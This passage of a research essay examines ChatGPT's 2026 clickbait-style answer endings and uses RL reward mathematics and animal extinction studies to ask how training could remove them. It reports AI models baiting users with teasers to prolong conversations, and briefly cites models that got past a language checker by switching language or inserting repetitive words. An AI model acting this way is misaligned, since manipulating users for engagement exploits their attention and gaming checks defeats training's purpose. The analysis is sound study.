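ChatGPT's habit of offering more at the end of an answer is older than the teasers that OpenAI acted against in March 2026. In August 2025 a Reddit user claimed to have found GPT-5's system prompt. According to TechBriefly's *GPT-5 system prompt leak reveals new rules* (2025), the prompt told the model to avoid phrases such as "Would you like me to" and "if you want, I can". Dataconomy reported that users of the forum Hacker News doubted the text was authentic and suggested it might be a decoy. If it was genuine, OpenAI was already using instructions to control how answers ended, presumably because the model made too many offers without them.

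The complaints of early 2026 were about something more like clickbait. MediaCat UK describes a Reddit discussion of 7 March in which users shared examples. One user had asked about the wolf cut, a shaggy haircut, and the answer ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake" that stylists make. Another user got an offer to reveal a "life changing hack" that would take three minutes.

The alleged prompt from August 2025 forbade both "Would you like…" questions and "If you want…" lines, which suggests that the two existed side by side rather than as successive steps towards clickbait.

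A new model may have caused the teasers. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March, four days before the Reddit discussion. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) promised more fluid conversations with fewer "unnecessary dead ends", and said that the model reflected user feedback. A model trained or instructed to avoid dead ends might well close with a line that invites a reply. But "dead ends" may simply have meant needless refusals, and the announcement doesn't mention teasers.

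OpenAI gave "If you want…" and "I can tell you these three things that…" as further examples of the style in its 16 March note about reducing teasers. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) reports that its writer, who had previously published custom instructions for suppressing the teasers, noticed a difference the day after the update. That is one person's impression, but a more systematic test soon suggested where the teasers had come from.

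The test appeared in *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher about to join Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The researcher first asked GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?" without a system prompt. This question often drew teasers on the ChatGPT website, but none of the 450 answers in the test contained bait. If the true rate had been 1%, there would have been only about a 1% chance of finding no bait in 450 answers.

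The researcher then gave eight models a random selection of questions from Alpaca Eval, a standard set of test prompts, again without a system prompt. A language model sorted the 864 answers and labelled three as bait, but the researcher reclassified all three after reading them. Offers of extra help were common.

| Model | Answers | Offered extra help | Just answered or asked for clarification |
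|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% | 27.4% |

Whether a model is found to produce bait depends partly on what counts as bait. Claude Opus 4.6 produced none here, yet it failed 36.3% of the hook checks in *EUDAIMONIA*, also without a system prompt. These results are compatible because *EUDAIMONIA* used casual conversations chosen to elicit hooks, and counted warm sign-offs and invitations to return as hooks. OpenAI's description of teasers is also broader than the LessWrong post's category of bait. Under the post's scheme, "If you want, I can draw up a schedule" would probably count as an offer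 of extra help, and the OpenAI models made many of these offers without a system prompt.

The researcher inferred that a change to ChatGPT's system prompt probably caused the outright bait, based on the runs without bait and on timing. Posts on Twitter suggested that several GPT-5 models had started to produce bait at about the same time, and all seemed to have stopped by 17 March. A company can change the system prompts of several models at once, whereas retraining each model would normally take longer. The researcher called the timing evidence "pretty speculative".

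The test resembles a functional analysis. The runs without a system prompt are the control condition, and the ChatGPT website is the test condition. But the website differs from the control in more than its prompt. It may also have used memory, tools or another version of the model. If the runs took place after 16 March, OpenAI might already have changed the models. A cleaner test would give one fixed model the same questions with and without the system prompt that ChatGPT used in early March.

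If the system prompt did produce the teasers, the remedy was to edit the prompt, which would take effect immediately, rather than to withhold reward. The prompt comes before the answer, so in operant terms it is a cue, not a consequence. Removing it is like taking a child out of the room where he shouts. If the model produces teasers only with the prompt, it would produce none in training runs that leave the prompt out, so removing the bonus would have no effect in those runs.

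Reward may still have played a part. The researcher allows that reinforcement learning could have left a latent tendency that the prompt brought out. An instruction to keep the conversation going might produce clickbait in one model and a sensible question in another, depending on what each was rewarded for in training. Separating the two influences would require giving the March prompt to copies of GPT-5.3 Instant saved before and after reinforcement learning and counting the teasers. If both copies produced them equally often, the prompt would be enough to explain them. If only the later copy did, reinforcement learning must have contributed, and the developers could then check whether the reward model scored answers with teasers higher. OpenAI's announcements include neither the prompt nor such a comparison, so it remains unknown whether ChatGPT's teasers ever had a reinforcer that the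 company could have withheld.

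## What withheld reward does to an output's probability

In the running example, training rewarded teasers, and the model now ends 80% of its answers with one. Whether that rate falls, and how fast, depends on how the developers change the reward. We can work out most of this from a case with only two possible endings.

### Two possible endings

Suppose every answer ends either with a teaser or plainly, and the answers are otherwise identical. Let p be the probability of a teaser. A network adjusts such a probability through its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 when the two endings are equally likely, about 1.4 when p is 0.8, and about −4.6 when p is 0.01. The average reward per answer is

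average reward = p × (teaser reward) + (1 − p) × (plain reward)

Training moves the log-odds in whichever direction raises this average, and by an amount proportional to how steeply it rises. A small increase in the log-odds increases p by p(1 − p) times as much, and every increase in p swaps some plain rewards for teaser rewards. Multiplying the two effects gives the expected gradient:

push on the log-odds = p(1 − p) × (teaser reward − plain reward)

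When p is 0.8, the first factor is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the push depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

| What the developers do | Teaser reward | Plain reward | Push at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bonus of 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | +0.032 |
| Raise the bonus to 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.08 |
| Remove the bonus | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Apply a penalty of 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.048 |
| Give zero reward to teaser answers | 0 | 1 | −0.16 |
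| Give zero reward to all answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the bonus is the closest match to extinction, but it doesn't remove the habit. Training stops raising the probability of a teaser, apart from a brief carry-over from the optimiser's momentum, but doesn't start lowering it. The model still ends 80% of its answers with a teaser because the new reward doesn't favour other endings.

The last row of the table shows that withholding reward from every output doesn't help either, because only relative reward matters. Mishra and colleagues prove more generally that subtracting the same baseline from every output's reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all the outputs must add up to 1, so an equal push on every output cancels out.

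### Why a pigeon stops pecking

A pigeon does stop pecking when the experimenter disconnects the food tray, even though no other behavior has started to produce food. This is probably because pecking takes effort and leaves less time for preening, resting and exploring, which have some value to the pigeon that the experimenter doesn't control. Pecking is worth more than any of these while it brings grain, but less once the grain stops, so the difference in reward becomes negative.

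A model has no counterpart to preening. Every answer has to end somehow, and a teaser doesn't reduce the reward unless the developers penalize it, which they might do by accident, for example by subtracting a little reward for length. If the extra sentence lowers the reward by 0.02, removing the bonus leaves a push of −0.0032, a fiftieth of the push from zero reward.

Teachers can increase the difference between their responses to good and bad behaviour by approving of the good as well as ignoring the bad, as they did in Madsen and colleagues' classrooms. Training a model requires such a difference, because withholding reward from teasers and plain endings alike should on average have no effect.

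### Penalties and zero reward

If two answers are identical except that one has a teaser, giving that one zero reward is the same as applying a penalty of 1. The two remedies have different effects when the answers also differ in quality. Suppose a careful answer gets a reward of 1 and a careless one gets 0.4. With a penalty of 0.3 for teasers, a careful answer with a teaser gets 0.7, which is still more than a careless answer without one. If teasers get zero reward instead, the careless answer scores higher, so training can lower the quality of the answers while it removes the teasers.

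Zero reward also hides differences in quality among answers with teasers, which make up four out of five answers at the start. A careful answer and a careless one both score 0 if they end with teasers, so comparing them teaches the model nothing about being careful. A fixed penalty lowers both scores equally and preserves the difference between them.

A penalty has to outweigh any reward that teasers still receive. If the developers keep the bonus of 0.2 and subtract 0.15, teasers still have a net bonus of 0.05 and continue to become more common, though more slowly.

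### The pull of the reference model

A KL penalty adds a second push, which doesn't depend on the reward:

KL push = −weight × p(1 − p) × (current log-odds − reference log-odds)

The reference model in the running example produces teasers 10% of the time, so its log-odds are about −2.2. The current model's log-odds are about 1.39, which is 3.58 higher. With a weight of 0.05, the KL push is −0.05 × 0.16 × 3.58, or about −0.029. While the bonus of 0.2 is in place, its push of +0.032 slightly outweighs the KL push, and the teaser rate would eventually settle at about 86%. When the developers remove the bonus, only the KL push remains, and the teaser rate falls back towards 10%.

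After the reward stops, the rate falls to roughly its earlier level, which on a graph would look very much like extinction. But the pull of the reference model causes the decline, which would stop at 10%. To lower the rate further, the developers need to score plain endings higher than attention-seeking ones. In this example, a penalty of 0.1 would bring the rate down to about 1.5%.

The choice of reference model therefore matters. If the developers correct the reward model and then start a new run with the 80% model as its frozen copy, the KL penalty will hold the teaser rate near 80%. In other runs the pull is negligible. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers who train models to reason often give the penalty a very low weight or drop it.

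### Scoring answers against their group

The formula averages over all the answers a model might produce, but training has to estimate that average from a few samples. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, uses the average reward of the rollouts from one prompt as its baseline. It usually also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of those rewards.

Suppose a group of eight contains six teasers, which earn 0, and two plain answers, which earn 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each teaser gets an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58, and each plain answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73. Under bonus removal, all eight earn 1, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

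If developers remove a bonus imperfectly, dividing by the standard deviation can give what remains the same effect as a much larger bonus. Suppose the corrected reward model still scores teasers 0.01 higher, and the answers in a group differ in nothing else. The differences from the baseline are tiny, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are as large as with a bonus of 0.5. In practice, differences in quality usually make the standard deviation much larger, which weakens the leftover bonus's effect. The version of GRPO that Mishra and colleagues analyse omits the division and avoids the problem.

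A very strong habit is hard to start removing. If the model ends 99% of its answers with a teaser, the chance that all eight rollouts in a group contain one is 0.99 to the eighth power, or about 92%. Those groups provide no training signal about teasers, even if teasers earn zero reward. A penalty doesn't help, because it lowers each score and the average by the same amount. Larger groups help, since with 64 rollouts the share of all-teaser groups falls to about 53%.

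A few rewarded outputs can be enough for a model to learn from, even when they are rare at first. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker rejected every answer written in English, even if it was correct, so at first almost nothing earned a reward. Progress was slow until the models found ways to pass the checker, and then their performance improved. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive words. The experiment is close to a case where outputs with a certain feature get zero reward and nearly every output has that feature. But if a checker rejects every answer to questions from some subject, training on that subject can at best plateau, as in the last row of the table above.

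Uninformative groups are common in ordinary training too. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths with 16 rollouts per problem. Nearly 45% of groups contained no correct answer early in the run, and about 35% still contained none at the end. The researchers recovered some signal by penalising wrong answers more heavily when the model had assigned them a higher probability, which raised first-attempt accuracy from 54.1% to 56.6%. This method would probably help less with a group of only teasers. The advantages in such a group would still add up to zero, so training would discourage the most common teasers and encourage rarer ones, without directly favouring plain endings.

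Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, deliberately discard groups in which every output fails. Their method only penalises known failures, and they argue that a group with no passing outputs gives no indication of where the probability should go instead. They therefore scale each penalty by the share of the group that passed the check. If six of eight outputs fail, the penalty is a quarter of its full strength, and if all eight fail, it is zero.

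After this training, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts across five benchmarks, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before either method. Removing the scaling made the results worse. With only one attempt, the model did better after GRPO, solving 37.2% of problems on the programming benchmark CodeContests compared with 26.9% after this training. A chatbot's user normally sees only one answer, so the advantage with 16 attempts may not carry over to removing teasers.

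### Why the last traces fade slowly

Suppose zero reward works and the teaser rate falls to 1%. The push is now 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about a sixteenth of its strength at 80%. The reward for a teaser hasn't changed, but the model now produces so few that training rarely compares one with a plain answer.

If each step changes the log-odds by exactly the push, the rate takes about 20 steps to fall from 80% to 10%, another 95 to reach 1%, and a further 900 or so to reach 0.1%. The learning rate changes the number of steps but not their proportions. A developer who sees the rate fall quickly in the first 20 steps could easily underestimate how long the rest will take. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 teasers a day in a product that gives 100 million answers a day.

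GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps only a little. It gives a rare teaser a large negative advantage when one is sampled, but if teasers make up 1% of outputs, about 92% of groups of eight contain none. The average push against teasers is still about a thirteenth as strong as it is when they make up 80%.

These figures treat each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a penalty for a teaser about kettles may also reduce teasers about haircuts. This should speed up the decline where prompts resemble each other. It has less effect on teasers that appear only in unusual conversations, because a penalty can't act on an output that training never samples. This is one reason suppressed outputs can return later.

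### Rewarding plain endings or penalising teasers

Zero reward can lower the teaser rate by making plain answers more probable, by making teasers less probable, or both. Which of these happens depends on the baseline. If it is 0, teasers have an advantage of 0 and plain answers +1, so all the learning comes from plain answers. If it is 1, teasers have −1 and plain answers 0, so all of it comes from penalising teasers. At p = 0.8, the expected push is the same:

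- Baseline 0: 0.2 × (+1) × (−0.8) = −0.16
- Baseline 1: 0.8 × (−1) × (+0.2) = −0.16

The first number in each line is how often the ending occurs, the second is its advantage, and the third is how fast its log-probability changes as the log-odds of a teaser rise. The two procedures estimate the same quantity in the gradient, though a psychologist would see them as different, one based on reward and the other on punishment.

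Rahman, Shen and colleagues tested this prediction on science questions in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). They trained models with the baseline fixed at 0, so that only correct answers had an effect, or at 1, so that only wrong answers did. With either 8 or 1,024 training questions, both versions reached about the same first-attempt accuracy as standard GRPO.

In earlier experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems with eight rollouts each, using only the correct answers, only the wrong ones, or both. The resulting models differed mostly in how varied their answers remained.

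| Training | Solved on the first attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO, using both | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Training only on correct answers made the model concentrate on a few solutions, so extra attempts helped less. The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B, where penalising wrong answers matched GRPO at about 94% on the first attempt, while rewarding only correct answers brought no improvement.

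Baseline theory doesn't predict these gaps, because it describes only the effect of a single small update, averaged over many samples. Rahman and colleagues note that the benefits of negative-only training appeared mainly over many attempts. They also suggest that implementation details may have contributed, such as clipping, which limits how far one update can change the policy.

For removing teasers, Zhu and colleagues' more useful result is that penalising a token pushes up the probabilities of the other tokens at that point in proportion to their current probabilities. Penalising teasers will therefore mostly produce whichever ending was the model's second most likely, whether that is a plain full stop or an offer of more help.

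Over a whole training run, rewarded answers may matter more than penalised ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, took answers from a fully trained model. For each saved copy from earlier in its training, they calculated whether the positive and negative parts of the next update would make those answers more or less likely. When Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters learned only from examples to avoid, the negative updates steadily moved them towards their final answers.

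In GRPO with a Gemma model, and in a related method with Pythia and Qwen models, the positive updates did this and the negative updates mainly worked against them. The researchers think the negative updates help the model keep exploring alternatives. This suggests that if training uses both kinds of update, the rewarded plain answers will influence how the model eventually ends its answers more than the penalised teasers will.

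### Side effects of penalties

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a penalty for a teaser also applies to the answer before it. Suppose two answers give the same correct instructions for descaling a kettle, but only one ends with a teaser. Training on the plain answer makes the instructions more likely, while training on the other makes them less likely. These effects should roughly cancel, but the model may learn less about giving good instructions.

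Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this kind of interference on maths problems. For each problem, they started from the same model, made one GRPO update based on eight rollouts, and checked how the likelihood of the correct answers changed. For some problems, it barely rose or fell. When they left the wrong answers out of the update, the likelihood often rose several times as much. The worst interference came from wrong answers that were nearly right, or that gave the right result in the wrong format. An answer that is excellent except for a teaser would be a similar case.

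Training Qwen-Math-1.5B only on correct answers, with no penalties for wrong ones, gave average scores 1.3% lower than GRPO. It worked better to weaken the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that did most to suppress correct answers. With teasers, developers could go further and penalise only the teaser's tokens, provided they can reliably find where it starts.

Penalising old examples carries a different risk, which is that the model's performance may collapse. Developers might collect thousands of teasers that users complained about and train against them repeatedly after the model has stopped writing anything similar. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) tested such updates in a simulated environment and found that performance collapsed when penalties fell on outputs far from what the current policy would produce. Removing or capping those penalties prevented the collapse, while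 removing the penalties on nearby outputs made little difference. The environment was much simpler than a language model, but the result favours penalising fresh outputs over a fixed collection of old ones.

### Does behaviour stay put when it doesn't affect the reward?

After bonus removal without a KL penalty, the two-output formula gives a push of zero, so the teaser rate should stay at 80%. Real training can still change the rate, sometimes because the rewards aren't equal. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes training in which some tasks accepted English names and machine-readable text and didn't require an answer in an Indian language. When a prompt drew answers in both Latin and Indian scripts, those in Latin script earned 0.168 more on average, though nobody had intended to reward it. Teasers might similarly earn more because they tend to accompany longer or more confident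 answers that the reward model prefers.

Even equal rewards may favour whichever output is already more common. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, simulated a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct and equally rewarded. Under GRPO, the policy concentrated on one of the three, even when all three started out equally likely. As long as some rollouts are wrong, correct ones have a positive advantage, and the most common correct output gets the most reinforcement because it appears most often. Chance differences in the first samples can therefore grow.

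If this applied to teasers, their rate might rise from 80% towards 100% after the bonus was removed. But the simulation treats each complete answer as a single option, whereas a language model generates the ending after the rest of the answer. If teasers are equally common after right and wrong answers, the reinforcement and discouragement they receive should cancel out on average, though chance could still push the rate up or down.

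A model's style can also drift when only its results earn reward. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) shows that a small Llama model's reasoning moved away from ordinary English, and even used words with altered meanings, after training that scored only its final answers to maths problems.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to combine four numbers to reach a target. Supervised fine-tuning had taught the model to admit failed attempts, and it admitted 67.7% of them. The researchers then trained it for 300 steps with GRPO, rewarding only correct solutions and using no KL penalty, and repeated the run 20 times.

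The average final admission rate was 62.8%, close to the starting rate. But individual runs ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, half above the starting rate and half below. The share of puzzles solved varied much less, from 34% to 49%. The average fits the prediction of little or no push, but it describes individual runs poorly.

Admitting failure is an imperfect example of behaviour that doesn't affect the reward, because admissions appear only in failed answers and so share those answers' negative advantages. In a test with three pairs of runs, shielding admissions from those negative advantages raised their rate by an average of 19 percentage points, but larger tests didn't show that shielding reliably narrowed the spread.

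A more neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question.", is closer to a teaser. The researchers included it in the training examples without any rule for when to use it, and after reinforcement learning its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When they instead tied it to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at step 300. This suggests that a habit is more likely to drift in frequency if the model hasn't learned a clear rule for when to use it.

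Very small changes in training could lead to very different results. The researchers restored one model from step 150 and continued its training ten times, changing only the random sampling of later rollouts. The final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%, although this was the widest spread in eight such tests. Changing only how the software divided the calculations into batches, which affects only rounding, produced rates from 19% to 85%.

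The results were more consistent when the researchers added a KL penalty, which discourages divergence from the original model, to failed but properly formatted answers. With a penalty weight of 0.04, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points, though the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the standard deviation fell from 28 to 9 points, and the model solved slightly more puzzles. Directly rewarding admissions could also restore them, but only while the model still produced some.

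Gemma and Phi models didn't show the same large spread in smaller experiments, so the spread isn't inevitable. But if developers remove a teaser bonus and the teaser rate falls from 80% to 50% in one run, they would need to repeat the run several times before attributing the drop to the change in reward.

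## Extinction bursts and whether a training run would show one

Suppose the developers remove the teaser bonus and the teaser rate climbs from 80% to 84% over the next few dozen steps. This might be an extinction burst, a temporary rise in a behaviour's rate or intensity soon after its reinforcer stops, as when a child whines more at first after a parent starts ignoring it. But chance or ordinary delays in the training software can also produce a rise. Telling these apart requires some idea of what causes the burst in people and animals, and researchers still disagree about that and about how to recognise one.

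### What counts as a burst

Whether a rise in behaviour counts as a burst depends on which earlier level researchers compare it with. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* suggests that bursts may look uncommon partly because the strict definition requires behaviour to exceed its highest level in the baseline, when it still produced the reinforcer. If a boy screamed 10, 14, 22 and 12 times in four baseline sessions, 20 screams in the first extinction session wouldn't count, although his baseline average was 14.5.

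Whether a burst shows up in the data also depends on the length of the observation. A rat that normally presses a lever 20 times a minute might press 40 times in the first minute without food, then 5 times in each of the next 29 minutes. Its average for the half-hour would be about 6 presses a minute, which looks like a steep decline even though its rate doubled at first. Many recent experiments therefore examine the first minute separately. Some bursts last longer. In *Intravenous fentanyl self-administration in male and female C57BL/6J and DBA/2J mice*, mice that had been pressing a lever for infusions of an opioid pressed it significantly more over their whole first session without the drug.

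A child can also whine louder without whining more often. *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion* measured how hard people pressed a button, and compared the first minute of extinction with the last minute of reinforcement. However, three of the ten participants in some comparison groups pressed hard at the start of every session, even while presses still earned a reward. The missing reward may therefore not be the cause of a forceful press just after a break.

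Food rewards also take time to eat, which leaves the animal less time to press. Suppose a rat eats for half of each minute and makes 20 presses in the other half. When the food stops, it presses at the same pace for the whole minute and makes 40. Its presses per minute have doubled, but its presses per minute of available time have stayed at 40. Whether this rat showed a burst depends on which rate the researcher reports.

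### How often bursts occur

Lerman and Iwata (1995), in *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment*, examined 113 data sets from applied research and found an extinction burst in 24% of them. Bursts occurred in 36% of cases when extinction was the only treatment and in 12% when therapists combined it with another procedure. Nobody assigned these treatments at random, so the cases that received extinction alone may have differed in other ways.

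Four years later, Lerman, Iwata and Wallace looked at 41 data sets from the treatment of self-injury. Nearly half showed a burst or an increase in aggression, and these were again less common when extinction was combined with other treatments. The figure is higher than in the first count partly because it includes aggression. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises behavioural research, reports that Muething and colleagues (2024) found bursts in 24% of 108 clinical cases, which matches the first count.

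The usual warning to parents, that ignored behaviour gets worse before it gets better, describes a minority of the clinical cases that researchers have counted. The warning may still be sensible, because a parent who expects a bad first evening is less likely to give in, and a family may find that the whining has got worse even when it doesn't meet a researcher's criterion.

*Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction* (Lambert, Hayward and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the value a person places on a reward predicts how much they respond during extinction. The participants were 90 adults with disabilities, nearly all of whom rolled a die to earn a snack or 30 seconds of music. To measure how much each person valued the reward, the researchers raised the number of rolls required by three after every second reward and recorded the last requirement the person met, called the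 breakpoint. After a later series of sessions with a fixed number of rolls per reward, the researchers stopped rewarding the rolls.

People with higher breakpoints reached higher peak rates during extinction, took longer to stop, and missed more rewards before stopping. But the breakpoint didn't predict the peak rate as a proportion of the person's own baseline, the measure closest to a burst. People who valued the reward more seem to have responded more throughout, without a proportionally larger surge. Even with price and recent consumption included, the statistical models explained less than 30% of the variation in any measure. Lambert and colleagues advise against using breakpoints to plan treatment.

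An earlier randomised trial by the same group, with 69 of these adults, varied the price and how much of the reward people had consumed just before extinction. Those who had consumed little persisted longer than those who were nearly sated, especially if the price had been high. No combination prevented bursts completely.

### Time that the reward used to take up

The most precise explanation of the burst starts from eating. It builds on the matching law, which Herrnstein, whose pigeon pecked 73,000 times without food, introduced in 1961. The law holds that animals divide their time among activities according to what each is worth to them. In simplified form, with P for the value of pressing the lever, E for the value of eating the food it delivers and O for the value of everything else:

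share of time spent pressing = P / (P + E + O)

Suppose P is 6, E is 6 and O is 3. The rat then spends 6/15 of its time pressing, or 40%. When the food stops, the rat has nothing to eat, so E drops out of the formula at once. P falls more slowly because it depends on an average of past rewards, weighted toward recent ones. At first P is still close to 6, so the share jumps to about 6/9, or 67%. It returns to 40% when P falls to 2, and drops to 25% when P reaches 1. The rat initially presses more because it no longer spends time eating, even though pressing is already losing value.

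If this is right, a reward that takes longer to consume should produce a larger burst. In *The extinction burst*, Shahan and colleagues (2025) trained rats with either one or six pellets for a response. When the rats received six, they responded less in the baseline, as expected with more to eat, and their response rate rose more in the first minute after the food stopped.

Rats in the experiment that had first gone through extinction after one-pellet rewards later showed a smaller burst when six-pellet rewards stopped, because their responding slowed down faster. The original theory doesn't cover this result. The model fitted it only after the researchers added a term for how animals learn to notice that rewards of different sizes have stopped, so the result doesn't count as a successful prediction.

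The formula also explains why a substitute reward should help. If another source of food with a value of 6 becomes available just as pressing stops producing food, it takes the place of E and the share stays at 40%. In the companion experiment, *The extinction burst: Effects of alternative reinforcement magnitude* (2025), rats received zero, one or six pellets from another source during extinction. Bursts were clear with no pellets, smaller and less common with one, and least of a problem with six. This agrees with the lower prevalence that Lerman and Iwata found in combined treatments.

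Toler (2025), in *Extinction Bursts Reexamined*, tested the role of eating more directly. Bursts were weaker when the animals could still eat, either because food arrived regardless of what they did or because another response produced it. Frustration could also explain that result, since an animal with food has less to be frustrated about. But in both experiments, bursts shrank or disappeared once the calculation of response rate allowed for time spent eating. Frustration doesn't predict this, because a frustrated rat should press faster during the time it isn't eating.

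Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Basic and applied research on extinction bursts* that this version of the matching law can account for how quickly the burst comes and goes, and that earlier theories can't. Shahan co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent endorsement. The theory handles some bursts less well. Extra time lets a person press a button more often, but it gives no obvious reason to press harder. Withholding a fentanyl infusion from mice doesn't free up eating time, although the drug may slow their pressing while it lasts, in which case its absence would also let them press more often.

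### Frustration, curiosity and trying harder

An older explanation is that losing an expected reward is frustrating, and that frustration energises whatever the animal was doing. This fits the example of someone jabbing at a lift button, and it can explain harder presses as well as more frequent ones. But frustration could also reduce the behaviour, as Skinner thought it did. He described pigeons that cooed, flapped their wings and moved rapidly about the box when their food stopped, and he suggested that this agitation interfered with pecking. Since frustration could lead to either a rise or a fall, the explanation needs a further rule to predict which will happen.

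Yamada and colleagues, who combined experiments on mice with a computer model, propose curiosity as the cause instead. In their account, an animal is drawn to an action partly because it expects the outcome to surprise it. While every press brings food, nothing is surprising and this attraction is weak. When the food stops, each press produces a large prediction error, the difference between the reward the animal expected and the one it got. The animal comes to expect more such errors, so pressing becomes more attractive for a while, even though it is worth less as a way to get food. A burst occurs if the added curiosity outweighs the lost value. After enough failures, the animal correctly predicts that nothing will happen, and both reasons to press are gone.

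Some biological evidence suggests that prediction errors matter. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) describes genetically modified mice whose dopamine neurons responded strongly to the results of the animals' own actions. These mice learned quickly and showed a large extinction burst, while mice with less responsive neurons showed almost none. Dopamine neurons briefly become less active when an expected reward doesn't arrive. But this doesn't settle whether the error makes the animal curious or frustrated, since both explanations begin with a wrong expectation.

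Anselme and Güntürkün focus more on why such a tendency would have evolved. A laboratory rat gains nothing from pressing harder once the dispenser is off. But in the wild, food that doesn't appear at the first attempt may be a little deeper in the soil, and a short, intense effort reveals whether it's there sooner than a long, weaker one. When European badgers don't find food quickly, they switch from digging with one foreleg to digging faster with both. Foxes hunting burrowing lizards dig harder and harder before giving up.

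These examples make the tendency look useful, but they resemble extinction less closely than the laboratory experiments do. A badger that hasn't yet reached its food isn't in quite the same position as a rat whose lever has stopped working, and digging may take more effort as the hole gets deeper. The evolutionary account is also compatible with any of the others. Natural selection could have favoured frustration or curiosity because either makes animals try harder.

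Individual experience can also strengthen the tendency to burst. In *Shaping the extinction burst* (2026), twenty rats earned three pellets for every response and went through extinction several times. When a burst brought back access to the food, the rats kept producing bursts in later rounds. Parents reinforce bursts in much the same way when they hold out through ten minutes of whining and give in at the loudest point.

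### Persistence after intermittent reward

Extinction bursts are most common when every response was previously rewarded. Lattal, Kuroda and Cook found little evidence of bursts in three experiments with pigeons and rats that had earned food only some of the time (*Early extinction effects following intermittent reinforcement*, 2020). Yet behaviour rewarded only occasionally usually takes longer to die out than behaviour rewarded every time. Anselme and Güntürkün note that this happens even when both groups of animals respond at the same rate before extinction begins.

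One reason is that occasional rewards make it hard to notice when rewards have stopped. If every press has produced food, a single failure is good evidence that the lever no longer works. But when each press has only a one-in-ten chance of producing food, ten presses in a row will fail about 35% of the time even if the lever still works. Leopards succeed in as few as 14% of their hunts. If hunts are independent, a leopard with that success rate would fail ten times in a row about 22% of the time, so one that gave up after ten failures would often abandon good territory.

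Psychologists have also proposed that animals learn to tolerate unrewarded attempts during training, so a longer run of failures upsets them less. Anselme and Güntürkün suggest that attention may also play a role. An animal used to constant reward looks for a reason when the reward stops and begins to notice its surroundings, whereas one used to failures stays focused on the task.

The effect appears in people, though less uniformly. In *Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance* (Mohamed, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), participants pressed buttons for points, which in the intermittent condition became available at unpredictable intervals averaging ten seconds. Once the points stopped, most participants kept pressing longer after intermittent reward than after continuous reward. But pressing tended to continue in both conditions, and the researchers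 say they need more work to explain why.

All of these explanations involve an individual that notices when rewards arrive, but a language model's input normally doesn't include its training reward. Any prediction about whether a run could produce a burst or unusual persistence therefore has to come from how the software calculates each update.

### Freed turns and outdated predictions

A language model doesn't spend time consuming its reward, as an animal does when it eats. In ordinary training each rollout is one answer, and scoring it takes up none of the answer's space, so removing the bonus frees no room for extra teasers.

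Something similar could happen in training on whole conversations with simulated users. Suppose the users accept every teaser, and the model spends its next turn revealing the secret without adding a new one. If it ends 80% of its other answers with a teaser, ten turns will contain about 4.4 teasers on average. If the users then stop accepting, every turn has room for a new teaser, so ten turns will contain about eight. The number per conversation nearly doubles although the weights are the same. Dividing the number of teasers by the number of turns that had room for one would remove the rise, as subtracting eating time did for Toler's animals.

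The nearest thing to a disappointed expectation is an outdated critic. The critic is the separate network that some training methods use to estimate the baseline. Before the developers remove the bonus, it has learned to predict an average reward of 1.16. Every answer now earns 1, so every answer has an advantage of −0.16 until the critic catches up. It may look as though the model is being punished for everything it does, but lowering every advantage equally still has no average effect on teasers:

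- Teasers: 0.8 × (−0.16) × (+0.2) = −0.0256
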